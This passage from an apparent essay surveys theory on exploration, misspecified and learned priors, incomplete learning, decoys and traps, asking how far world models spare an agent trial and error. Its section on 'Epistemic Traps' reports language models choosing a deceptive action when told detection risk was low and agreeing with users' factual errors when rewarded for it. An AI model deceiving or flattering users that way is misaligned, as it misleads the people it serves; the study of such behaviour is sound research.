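Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, study how much a slightly wrong model learned beforehand helps an agent. Their agent has extracted a few basic patterns from data on related systems. It treats the new system as a weighted mix of these patterns, so it has to learn only the weights. For example, a heating company might assume that rooms differ only in their insulation and the power of their heaters. No such mix fits the new system exactly, so the model is misspecified.

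With m unknown weights, k controls and a distance δ between the learned patterns and the right ones, expected regret over T steps is at most of order

log² T + √(mk) · √T · log T + √δ · T

Without the patterns, the best achievable regret is of order √(k²nT) for n state variables and k controls. With 100 state variables, 10 controls and 5 weights, using the patterns reduces the number multiplying √T from 100 to about 7, ignoring constants and logarithms. If ordinary control already reveals the weights, the √T term disappears and early regret grows only as a power of log T.

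The last term is the lasting loss caused by the wrong patterns. If δ is 0.0001, this term overtakes the √T term after about 500,000 steps, although the omitted constants could change that number a lot. From then on, the agent may lose about the same amount at every step, however much data it collects. Lee and colleagues say that the agent can avoid this only by correcting the patterns as well as the weights. A nearly correct model can therefore save the agent much early exploration, but an agent that never revises its model may eventually do worse than one that started from nothing.

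### What nearby models leave undecided

The examples differ in how easily the agent can discover that its model is wrong. In 2021, Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures this. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* extends it to environments that change from round to round.

The coefficient is the smallest penalty the agent can guarantee in a game that starts from its current estimate of the environment. The agent decides how often to take each action, and an opponent then picks any environment in the model class. The penalty is the agent's regret in that environment, minus γ times the difference between what it would observe there and what its estimate predicts. The number γ sets how much regret a given amount of information offsets.

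A high coefficient means that, for every mix of actions the agent might choose, some environment resembles the estimate under that mix but the mix does badly in it. If the coefficient is low, the agent has a way of acting that either does well or produces observations that contradict the estimate. Graves and Lai's confusing worlds look exactly like the real one while the agent takes the best action, whereas the coefficient also covers worlds that look only nearly the same.

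Suppose the agent estimates that a million actions all pay nothing, but one of them may pay 1. If the agent sees only the reward of the action it takes, its best strategy is to choose uniformly at random. It has a one-in-a-million chance per round of finding the good action, and the coefficient stays close to 1 until γ reaches the hundreds of thousands. If the agent sees every action's reward in each round, the coefficient falls to zero when γ is about 0.5. The estimate is equally close to the truth in both cases, but in the second the agent can correct it after a single round.

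For environments that don't change, Foster and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on regret that both scale with this coefficient, under some technical conditions. Their result suggests a better test of a world model than its average accuracy. The test is whether other models that fit the evidence about as well would lead the agent to different actions, and whether the agent would soon notice if one of them were true.

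### From competence to a model, and back

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, work in the opposite direction, from an agent's performance to its model. Their environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see. Its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, to be completed in order, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

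They prove that the choices of such an agent contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's rules. If an action leads to a certain result with probability P, anyone who knows how the agent responds to different goals can work out P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method resembles offering the agent a series of bets. For example, the goal might be to take an action 100 times and get a certain result either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these two outcomes. Changing the 30 to other numbers shows where the agent switches from one choice to the other, which reveals roughly how likely the result is.

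If an event has a probability of 0.5, an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1) on goals of 101 steps must encode that probability to within about 0.07. If it does as well on goals of 10,001 steps, it must encode the probability to within about 0.007. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode it to within about 0.02 at that length. But an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

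They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the reconstructed model still became more accurate as they learned to handle longer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the theory to agents that do well only on average, choose partly at random, or see only part of the environment. An agent that sees only part of the environment must keep track of whatever helps it predict what it will see, but its choices don't necessarily reveal the environment's underlying rules.

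These results support part of the argument that the need to explore limits an agent. Richens and colleagues conclude that how well an agent can generalise depends on how well it can learn how the world works. Where an agent can't learn an accurate enough model beforehand, it will have to learn while acting, at whatever speed the environment allows. The theorem doesn't show how common such situations are in the real world, or how much experience a good learner would need in them.

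The converse of the theorem also fails, because an agent with an accurate model may still perform badly if it plans poorly. A beginner can know the rules of chess perfectly and still lose. Richens and colleagues note that planning errors could make an agent fail their test of competence even if it has learned a world model.

The accuracy that the theorem guarantees may be too low even with perfect planning. Suppose every action has two equally likely results, and a planner's model gets each probability wrong by 0.07. Over 101 steps, the simulation lemma's bound on the error in a policy's predicted reward is more than 80% of the largest possible total. The original agent may succeed because its errors happen not to affect its choices, but errors in the reconstructed model may affect a planner's choices on a new task.

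Rare events are a further problem. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the agent with 101-step goals may be wrong about that probability by about 0.015, so its model could leave the event out altogether. This might not affect the goals the agent was tested on, but it could ruin a new plan that depends on the event never happening.

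## Priors learned from earlier tasks

An agent with a nearly correct world model may have learned it from its own earlier tasks or from records of what people tried. Somebody explored in either case, so the agent may only have shifted the regret from exploration to an earlier time rather than avoided it. Theorists study this as meta-learning, in which an agent uses many earlier tasks to learn a prior, or a learning procedure, for new ones.

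### Learning which prior is right

*Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that faces m bandit tasks in turn, each with K arms and T rounds. The arms' mean rewards differ from task to task but are drawn from the same prior. For example, a film service could treat each new customer as a task, since customers differ but their tastes follow a common pattern. The agent doesn't know this prior, so it starts with a meta-prior, which is a probability distribution over possible priors.

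In each task, the agent does the following:

1. It draws one candidate prior at random from its current beliefs.
2. It runs Thompson sampling with that prior until the task ends.
3. It multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely that candidate made the rewards it saw, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

One of their simulations has two arms and two candidate priors. Under the first prior, arm 1 pays out 75% of the time on average and arm 2 pays out 25% of the time. The second prior swaps these rates. An agent that knew which prior was right could name the better arm in about 98.5% of tasks before trying either. The agent starts with even odds on the two priors, but if it learns that arm 1 pays out 70% of the time in the first task, the odds on the first prior rise to about 30 to 1, even without any evidence about arm 2. So the agent may already know most of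 what the tasks have in common when it starts the second one.

### Costs that recur and costs that don't

Kveton and colleagues split the regret in each task into two parts. The first is the regret that Thompson sampling would have with the true prior. It recurs in every task, because an agent that knows the prior still has to learn which arm is best. The second comes from using a wrong prior, and it shrinks as the agent completes more tasks. In task s it is at most proportional to 1/√s, so its total over m tasks is at most proportional to √m, while the first part's total grows in proportion to m.

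Their bound on the second part is of order KT²√m. The T² appears for much the same reason as in the earlier penalty for a slightly wrong prior. With two arms and 20 tasks of 200 rounds, this term is about 360,000, but the agent plays only 4,000 rounds and loses less than one unit in most of them, so the bound is uninformative. In simulations of that size, the agent's regret was far below the bound. After a few tasks, its regret per task was close to that of an agent that knew the true prior.

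*No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (Basu and colleagues, 2021) proves a much better bound for an agent that averages over all the candidate priors, weighted by probability, instead of committing to one for a whole task. For K unrelated arms, the bound on the extra regret from not knowing the prior is of order √(KmT) + Km, ignoring logarithms. In one simulation, this agent had about 30% less regret than Kveton and colleagues' version. In another, where the rewards depended on two features, it had less than a third of that version's regret.

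*Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to tasks that arrive in any order or run at the same time. Its bound separates the regret from learning what the tasks have in common from the regret from learning each task. Suppose each task has two arms and 200 rounds, and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each arm's mean reward varies from task to task around an average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent's initial uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of 0.5. The table leaves out a factor common to each column and a small constant, so only the comparisons matter.

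| Agent | 10 tasks, total | 10 tasks, each | 1,000 tasks, total | 1,000 tasks, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the prior from the start | 118 | 11.8 | 11,800 | 11.8 |
| Learns the prior from its tasks | 163 | 16.3 | 11,900 | 11.9 |
| Treats each task as unrelated to the others | 272 | 27.2 | 27,200 | 27.2 |

Learning the prior adds about 45 to the upper bound on regret over 10 tasks, more than a quarter of the total. Over 1,000 tasks, it adds about 97, less than 1% of the total. The bound never falls below 11.8 per task, however many tasks the agent completes. Hong and colleagues say they have no matching lower bound, so actual regret could be well below all of these figures.

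The regret that recurs in each task depends on how much the tasks differ. Basu and colleagues point out that if arm 1 is the best in every task, an agent that knows this has no regret. If the tasks vary as much as the agent's initial uncertainty about their average, earlier tasks help very little, and Kveton and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared in such cases.

Each task also provides only one observation of the prior, however long the task lasts. In the example, even an agent that learned an arm's exact mean in one task would know the average across tasks only to within 0.1. To learn what tasks have in common, the agent therefore needs experience of many tasks rather than long experience of a few.

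Learning a useful prior can require many more tasks when each task has more steps. In *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025) study an agent that repeats each L-step task N times and learns a prior over the total future reward of each action. If the agent already knows how much tasks vary and has to learn only their average, its guarantee becomes better than that of an agent without a learned prior after about L² tasks. If it must also learn how much they vary, this takes about N²L² tasks. With 10 steps and 100 repetitions, that is about 100 tasks in the first case and a million in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. The larger number may partly reflect a conservative proof, since both versions did well after brief exploration in simulations of a recommendation service.

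### What a perfect prior can and can't save

Suppose an agent has finished this learning and knows the distribution of environments exactly. In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove two seemingly conflicting results about how much regret this knowledge saves.

The first result is negative and concerns bandits whose mean rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with a prior that varies smoothly and gives some weight to every region of that range. Ye and colleagues compare the best possible algorithm that knows the prior with a standard one that knows only the number of rounds. As the number of rounds grows without limit, knowing the prior cuts regret by at most a factor of 16. They suspect the true factor could be arbitrarily close to 1, in which case the prior would eventually reduce regret very little.

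The prior contains a fixed amount of information, but a longer run requires finer distinctions. Over a million rounds, the agent benefits from telling apart arms whose means differ by roughly 0.001. Over a trillion rounds, differences of about 0.000001 also matter. A smooth prior always leaves some chance that two arms are this close and gives almost no information about which one is better, so the agent has to learn that from data, as it would without the prior.

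The second result fixes the number of episodes, meaning complete runs of a task. During training, the agent builds a short list of policies, each with the total reward it should earn, so that nearly every environment has a suitable policy on the list. In a new environment, it tries the policy with the highest promised reward and drops it if the actual rewards don't match the promise. Over T episodes, its regret is at most of order

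√(C·T) + C

up to a logarithmic factor on the first term. Here C is the smallest number of environments that together make up all but 1/√T of the probability. The numbers of states and actions don't appear in the formula.

For example, suppose an agent plays a million episodes of 10 steps each, with a million states and 10 actions, and the total reward per episode is at most 1. The usual bound for an agent without training is of order 10 million, which is more than the 1 million it could lose. If 50 environments make up 99.9% of the probability, the bound for the trained agent is of order 7,100. The logarithmic factor could raise this to about 98,000, or a tenth of the available reward. Ye and colleagues also show that for some distributions no algorithm can do much better than √(C·T). If every environment is equally likely and each has its own best action, C is the full number of environments,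 and training doesn't help.

The results are compatible because they describe different stages of learning. A prior can save the agent a long search at the start, but it helps less and less with the fine adjustments that follow. The results also apply to different distributions over environments. The first requires a continuous range of environments with near-ties between arms. The second depends on the number of separate environments, and is useful only when a modest number of them cover most of the probability.

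The fixed number of episodes matters more than the factor of 16 for how fast an AI could gain capability. By the time the limiting result applies, average regret per round is already close to zero, so a factor of 16 in the remaining regret hardly affects what the agent can do. *ParetoBandit* (2026) shows a similar pattern in practice, in a system that learns which language model should handle each request. Priors from historical data lowered the system's regret mainly in the early phase. Some runs without these priors had more than twice the typical regret, but no run with them did. Operators could leave out the priors without harming long-run performance.

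An agent that gets only one attempt never gets past the early phase. Ye and colleagues give an example in which a different action gives a reward of 1 in each environment, and all other actions give none. With 100 equally likely environments, an agent that knows this distribution perfectly but can't try any actions first will miss 99% of the available reward on average, because it doesn't know which environment it is in.

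### Language models as priors

A large language model has learned from far more human experience than any bandit algorithm, so it is an obvious source of priors. Given that a news site's user often reads about technology, a language model can predict that they probably won't click on a local sports report. An ordinary bandit algorithm would have to learn this from clicks.

*Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) uses a language model to generate artificial user data and trains a recommendation algorithm on them before it serves real users. The paper attributes the method's success to moving exploration into the artificial data, where bad recommendations don't affect real users. The algorithm then starts with rough estimates of user preferences and explores the more promising options. The method can work only to the extent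 that the artificial users resemble real ones.

*Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) tests an algorithm that treats a language model's reward predictions as extra data. The predictions helped where the model knew the subject, but did harm where the features were too opaque to give it much basis for a guess. Even when the model knew the subject, a badly framed prompt could raise regret above that of the same algorithm without a language model. The paper therefore weights the predictions by the accuracy of earlier ones and reduces their weight as real data accumulate. This safeguard had weaknesses, particularly where prediction errors were small.

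*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds few papers with strong theoretical guarantees. It notes that one method starts from model-generated knowledge and has bounds that depend heavily on how accurate that knowledge is.

A language model can also do the exploring itself. Researchers describe the problem in a prompt, add each choice and reward to the text, and ask the model for its next choice. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to learn from the text alone. In one test from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the model recommends one of 5, 10 or 20 films each round to a user whose age, job, location and preferences appear in the prompt. The test lasts only 50 rounds.

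Language models have often explored badly in such tests. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) summarises experiments from 2025 in which they played bandits and simple games. The models greedily settled on options that had looked good early, favoured options that came up often, and failed to act on knowledge they already had. This last failure illustrates the earlier point that an accurate world model doesn't guarantee good choices.

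*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) compared people, language models and bandit algorithms on standard psychology experiments. All of them had low regret with two arms. With four arms, people had the lowest regret, and the language models and algorithms did much worse. Letting three of the models reason in writing before each choice reduced their regret substantially.

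Giving the model a sound procedure may help too. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) had language models carry out posterior sampling, the general method behind Thompson sampling, using a separate model for each step and writing out the beliefs in words. With five arms and 100 rounds, this approach had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling at one setting of the sampling step. The advantage may be specific to short runs, where exploring somewhat less than usual can lower regret.

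Both papers date from spring 2025, and models have improved greatly since, so their results are weak evidence about current systems and weaker still about a superintelligence. The poor exploration seems to come more from how the models used information than from a limit on what could be learned from it. The dependence on accurate prior knowledge should last longer, because in theory ideal Bayesian agents have it too.

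### Who paid for the prior

Someone who thinks the need for exploration is fundamental can reply that these methods only move the trial and error to earlier tasks and to the people whose records a model learned from. Ye and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of C·T training environments, or about 50 million in the example above, and has to find a nearly optimal policy in each. That takes far more trial and error than the million episodes it is supposed to improve. The agent's later regret is low partly because the definition of regret leaves out training. In the same way, a language model that knows how to repair a boiler has benefited from the mistakes of many plumbers.

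This is right about where knowledge comes from, but the total regret isn't fixed. In the table, the total over 1,000 tasks is 27,200 if the agent treats them as unrelated and 11,900 if it learns what they share. Learning the prior accounts for only about 97 of the 11,900. Most of the difference comes from exploration the agent skipped because it didn't have to rediscover the same facts in every task.

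This reply is stronger for a digital agent, because its copies inherit the prior and can also learn one together. Hong and colleagues show that running tasks at the same time raises regret somewhat, because each copy acts before seeing what the others have learned. For the tasks in the table, their bound on the extra regret from learning the prior rises by at most about 42%, however many tasks run at once, provided each copy first tries both arms.

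If each copy has a different task, the copies still don't share the recurring regret. A thousand copies serving a thousand customers must each learn what their own customer wants. If all of them face the same task and pool their results, they can share this learning too. Worst-case total regret is then of order √(K·m·T) instead of m·√(KT), which is about 32 times lower for 1,000 copies.

Whether the exploration behind a prior slows an AI down also depends on when it was done. Mistakes that people made decades ago don't delay a system that can read about them, and mistakes in a simulator use only computing time. The accounting argument therefore implies a limit on future speed only where the earlier tasks and records lack something the agent needs. Somebody still has to explore in those cases, because copying the agent doesn't supply the missing data. If a learning algorithm transfers to new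 fields, as Forethought expects, the agent would need less data, but still some.

### A task unlike the earlier ones

The guarantees for learned priors assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. Ye and colleagues leave open the case where the distribution changes. In that case, a learned prior can be worse than none, because the agent's confidence comes from tasks unlike the ones it now faces.

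Suppose the agent in the earlier example has learned from many tasks that arm 1 averages 0.5 and arm 2 averages 0, each varying by about 0.1 from task to task. In a new task from a different source, arm 1 still averages 0.5, but arm 2 averages 0.7. Thompson sampling with the learned prior has only about a 2% chance of trying arm 2 at all in 200 rounds. The agent will almost certainly lose 0.2 in every round, or 40 in total, twice what it would lose on average by choosing at random.

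More rounds don't necessarily make up for errors in a learned model. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) studies agents that learn a predictive model from earlier data and use it to guess the outcomes they haven't seen. Its bound on average regret per round includes a penalty for model errors that doesn't shrink as the number of rounds grows. The paper argues that this penalty isn't merely a weakness of the proof. The usual guarantees for Thompson sampling assume a vague prior that makes the agent try every arm enough. A prior that underrates the best arm may keep the agent from trying that arm enough.

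One precaution is to use a wider prior than the one estimated from earlier tasks. Zhou and colleagues do this to allow for errors in their estimate of how much tasks vary. If the agent in the example assumed a variation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, it would have about a one-in-eight chance of trying arm 2 in the first round. But the extra exploration increases regret in ordinary tasks. As a rough guide to the increase, Hong and colleagues' bound would be about 22 per task instead of 11.8 if tasks really varied by 0.3. An agent that took this precaution might give up about two-thirds of what it had gained by learning the prior.

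Smaller errors do less harm. Kveton and colleagues gave their agent a wrong meta-prior in some simulations and found that this had a relatively minor effect, and Basu and colleagues' method also performed well despite a wrong one. In both cases, though, the agent could correct its mistake over many tasks that shared a prior. For a single task where high regret is unacceptable, Ye and colleagues recommend finding a training environment close to the real one instead of training on a wide variety of environments. To follow this advice, developers must already know a good deal about the real environment.

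## How an agent that stops exploring can stay wrong

The agent that had learned from earlier tasks to expect little from arm 2 almost never tried that arm, so it almost never discovered that arm 2 was now better. More experience of arm 1 wouldn't have corrected the error. Economists have studied errors like this since the 1970s, mostly in firms and governments. Such errors can persist even in an agent that reasons perfectly, so they are a particular danger for an agent that trusts its world model enough to stop exploring.

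### A price that teaches nothing

In 1974, Michael Rothschild treated a shop's choice of price as a bandit problem, as *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) recounts. Each price is an arm, and the seller starts with a prior over demand and values a sale today more than the same sale next year. Rothschild showed that even a seller who uses its information as well as possible may settle on the inferior price and keep it forever, which economists call incomplete learning. After some bad luck with the better price, the seller decides that another trial probably won't pay for itself, so it stops trying that price and gets no more evidence about it.

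Andrew McLennan later showed that it can also happen when the seller can charge any price in a continuous range. Suppose average daily sales at price p are either 10 − p or 16 − 3p. A seller that gives the first line a probability of one-third, and maximizes expected revenue for the day, will charge 3. Average sales at that price are 7 on both lines, so the seller's beliefs stay the same and it charges 3 again the next day. If the first line is true, the best price is 5, and the seller loses an average of 4 out of a possible 25 in revenue every day.

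A seller can get stuck even if, unlike this one, it values information. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) studies a freight pricing policy that considers what it could learn from its next observation. The policy can still settle on a price at which two candidate models make the same prediction.

*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that the results of Rothschild and his successors depend on the agent discounting future rewards. The Gittins index rule scores each arm based on what the agent knows about it and picks the arm with the highest score. With discounting, this rule can lead to incomplete learning, but F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version learns completely.

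### Beliefs that fit everything the agent sees

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described a similar problem in games with several players in 1993. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player chooses the best action given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything the player observes but may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. A café owner who never opens on Sundays because she wrongly believes nobody would come can be right about every other day and never discover her mistake. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, her beliefs about Sundays would have to be right too.

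A self-confirming equilibrium in this sense assumes that the truth is among the possibilities each player considers. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, drop that assumption. In their equilibrium, an agent still acts optimally given its beliefs, but those beliefs need only be the best fit within its model class. They measure fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighting each action by how often the agent takes it, so the agent's behaviour affects which model fits best. They prove that if the agents' behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

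One of their examples is a monopolist with no costs that can charge either 2 or 10. On average, it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The true demand line is 42 − 4p, but the monopolist considers only lines with intercepts between 33 and 40 and slopes between −3.5 and −3. If it always charged 2, the best-fitting line would predict 10 sales at the high price, for revenue of 100, so it would raise its price. If it always charged 10, the best-fitting lines would predict at least 26 sales at the low price, so it would cut its price again. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 about one time in 36, and each time it earns 48 less on average than it would by charging 2.

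This monopolist keeps trying both prices, so it doesn't lack data. It expects to sell nearly 7 units at the high price and sells only 2, but no line in its model class fits its sales better. In a self-confirming equilibrium, by contrast, what the agent observes matches what it expects.

Some wrong models do no harm. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a worker who wrongly believes that the marginal tax rate is the same at every income. The worker still estimates the rate correctly at the income he expects to earn, so he works the right amount.

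### American inflation

The best-known historical application is Thomas Sargent's account of American inflation. Esponda and Pouzo give a simple version, in which a government tries to minimize the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment. Only surprise inflation reduces unemployment, and the public correctly anticipates the government's policy, but the government believes that higher inflation always lowers unemployment.

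Suppose that unemployment averages 6% whatever the government does, and that each percentage point of surprise inflation lowers it by half a point. The government will settle on inflation of 3%. Each point of random variation in inflation changes unemployment by half a point, so the data exactly fit the government's belief that higher inflation lowers unemployment. It calculates that reducing inflation to zero would raise unemployment to 7.5%, which it considers worse. But unemployment would stay at 6% as long as the public expected the change.

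Sargent's 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation* uses this idea to help explain why inflation rose from about 1% a year in the early 1960s to more than 13% in 1980, then fell to about 3% by 1983. In one of his explanations, officials kept re-estimating the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, giving recent data more weight. A run of chance events could then make the trade-off seem to disappear, which would lead them to cut inflation.

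Other economists dispute this history. Christina and David Romer argued in 2002 that officials in the 1970s had mostly stopped believing in a permanent trade-off, but were too optimistic about how low unemployment could go without raising inflation. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha found in 2006 that changes in the size of economic shocks explained the data better than changes in how officials set policy. Sargent himself offered another explanation in a 2005 model with Timothy Cogley, in which the central bank already favours the correct theory by the 1970s but delays cutting inflation because a theory it considers less likely predicts terrible results. If that is right, a mistaken fear can keep an agent from running a test even when the agent thinks the fear is probably unfounded.

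### Decoys

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when an agent can do without exploration. Their greedy algorithm starts with some warm-up data and then never takes an action just to learn. In each round, it finds the model in its class that best fits all the rewards so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that model.

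The result depends on whether the model class contains a decoy, which is a wrong model whose best action is actually inferior but gives exactly the reward the model predicts. Suppose arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.5 and arm 2 gives 0.8, but the agent believes arm 2 gives only 0.3. It keeps choosing arm 1 and gets the average reward it expects, so it sees no evidence against its belief about arm 2. Over 100,000 rounds, it collects on average 30,000 less reward than it would have from arm 2.

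Decoys are closely related to Graves and Lai's confusing worlds. If the agent were in the world it believes in, the real world would be a confusing one. A consistent algorithm would try arm 2 often enough to tell the two worlds apart, but the greedy algorithm doesn't.

If the class is finite and contains no decoy, the greedy algorithm succeeds from any warm-up data. After t rounds, its expected regret is at most the number of warm-up rounds plus a term of order

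(K/Γ)² · ln t

Here K is the number of arms, and Γ is the smallest nonzero error that any model in the class can make about an arm's mean. The greedy algorithm succeeds because playing an inferior arm for long enough reveals that it is inferior, as with the earlier pair of arms whose means summed to 0.9. Slivkins and colleagues show that any algorithm that stops playing arms it has identified as inferior would also succeed, so the success is due to the agent's prior knowledge rather than to the greedy algorithm.

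If there is a decoy and the algorithm starts with one sample of each arm, there is some chance that it picks the decoy's arm in every later round, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof shows only that this chance is at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)), where Γ now measures the same gap for the decoy. For two arms and a gap of 0.1, this lower bound is about 10⁻⁸⁷ if the unknown constant in the exponent is 1.

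The true chance can be far higher. Suppose the agent in the example considers only the two worlds described, and rewards have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. It will believe in the wrong world if its one sample of arm 2 is below 0.55, which happens about 40% of the time. Later rewards from arm 1 can't correct this belief, because arm 1 has the same reward distribution in both worlds. With 100 warm-up samples of arm 2, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

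Slivkins and colleagues also find decoys for almost all linear bandits and almost all Lipschitz bandits. In a Lipschitz bandit, the agent knows only that similar actions have similar rewards. They make both classes finite by rounding the possible values to a grid. In the linear case, decoys arise because errors can cancel out. Suppose a machine has two switches. Turning the first one on adds 0.6 to the reward and turning it off subtracts 0.6, while the second switch adds or subtracts 0.2 in the same way. The best setting is both on, which gives a reward of 0.8. An agent might believe that turning the first switch on adds only 0.2 and that turning the second one off also adds 0.2. It then turns the first on and the second off, expecting 0.4, and gets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

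But the agents in these results know only the general form of the rewards. If the agent knew each switch's effect to within 0.1, turning both switches on would be best in every model it still considered possible, so there would be no decoy. A nearly correct model therefore prevents this kind of error if the remaining uncertainty can't change which action is best.

Some decoys also do little damage. If the reward follows a curve with a single peak, a decoy may put the peak slightly to one side of the true one. The agent then loses little reward at each step, just as a seller loses little profit by setting a price slightly wrong. The agent's regret grows forever, but it still performs almost as well as possible.

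### What a test is worth

The agent in the example might still try arm 2 if it had some doubt. Suppose one try would show whether its belief is right. If the belief is right, the agent loses 0.2 by trying. If the belief is wrong, the agent gains about 0.3 in each of 100,000 rounds, or 30,000 in all. Trying arm 2 is therefore worthwhile for a patient agent if it thinks the chance that its belief is wrong is more than 0.2/30,000, or about 7 in a million.

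Noise raises this threshold because the agent then needs many tries to learn anything. Discounting future rewards raises it too. At a discount of 1% per round, the agent's entire future is worth only as much as 100 rounds at full value. The table gives the approximate probability above which the agent should start testing, assuming it can stop whenever the results look bad.

| Rounds' worth of reward the agent cares about | One try settles it | Noise with a standard deviation of 1 |
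|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0007% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |

With noise, an agent above the threshold may start testing but give up too soon. Suppose it cares about 100,000 rounds and assigns the truth a probability of 1 in 10,000. It should start trying arm 2, but it will give up for good about half the time, even though arm 2 is better. With a probability of 1 in 1,000, it will give up only about 5% of the time. Like Rothschild's seller, the agent may never learn the truth even though it reasons correctly.

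If the agent gives the truth a probability of exactly zero, it will never see a reason to test, however patient it is. Even forcing it to test may not help. Suppose every model it considers gives arm 2 a mean reward of at most 0.4. After thousands of tries with an average reward of 0.8, it will conclude that the mean is 0.4 and go back to arm 1.

### Language models with fixed beliefs

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Esponda and Pouzo's theory to AI agents. It tests models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families in a game with two actions. The honest action always earned 10. The deceptive action earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if the model got caught, so deception was better only if the chance of getting caught was below 45%.

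The researchers used system prompts to give the models different beliefs about this risk. Models whose prompts put the risk at 10% or less deceived almost every time, even when the true risk was close to 100%. At a true risk of 100%, deception earns 110 less per round than honesty, or 5,500 less over a 50-round run. Models whose prompts put the risk at 90% or more almost never deceived, even when there was no risk.

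This is weak evidence that AI agents get stuck this way on their own. The prompts supplied the mistaken beliefs, so the models may have been following instructions. The models also could see only the last 10 rounds.

In another experiment, the researchers varied how often a model was rewarded for agreeing with a user's factual mistake and how often for correcting it. When both answers were rewarded more than half the time, the models often kept agreeing with the user. Results varied widely between runs, which the researchers attribute partly to chance early in a run. This is closer to how the greedy algorithm behaves, but the runs were short and most of the models were much less capable than today's best.

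### When a test might be fatal

So far, a mistaken test has reduced the agent's reward only slightly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies what happens if the agent believes that a single test could ruin it. The agent is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that gives some prior weight to every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

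Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with an ordinary prior and any computable policy, however bad, and add one environment. This environment behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward from then on if the agent departs from it. They give this environment most of the prior weight, for example about 99%. Following the policy provides no evidence against this environment, so its weight never falls. The expected value of departing is therefore at most about 1% of the maximum reward, and the agent conforms as long as it expects more than that from following the policy.

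A longer horizon doesn't make such an agent more willing to explore, because the feared loss would last as long as the possible gain. Suppose an agent now earns 0.5 per round and could earn 0.8 by trying something new, but would earn nothing from then on if its fear were correct. It should try only if it thinks the chance of success is above 62.5%, whether it has a hundred rounds left or a billion.

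The theorem shows that giving some weight to the true environment isn't always enough for an agent to learn to act well. Leike and Hutter construct these priors to be bad, so the theorem doesn't show that a sensible agent would have one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to classes of environments that don't contain the agent's own weighted mixture of them.

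However, the fear that an agent will stay wrong is sometimes justified. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that look identical, and it can't go back. One leads to the highest possible reward forever and the other to no reward. Whatever rule the agent uses, it has at least a 50% chance of choosing the wrong door in at least one of the two possible arrangements. Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake like this a trap, and most regret guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps.

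*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) returns to the theorem that an agent guaranteed to eventually act optimally will probably destroy or disable itself. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that an action that has always failed will start to work. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 5,000 attempts is more than 99%.

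In this version of the theorem, with probability 1, any given event either happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that couldn't destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act. The result assumes that the environment never lets the agent earn nearly the maximum reward forever.

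The guarantee offers little protection because it compares the agent only with the best policy available from its current position. An agent in a trap, where every action gives zero reward, therefore counts as optimal.

An agent that can rule out most environments can skip much of this exploration. But in the LessWrong thread on Cohen and Hutter's earlier version, Cohen said that an agent with realistic uncertainty must still either forgo some knowledge, and perhaps some good policies, or destroy itself.

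### Ways out and what they cost

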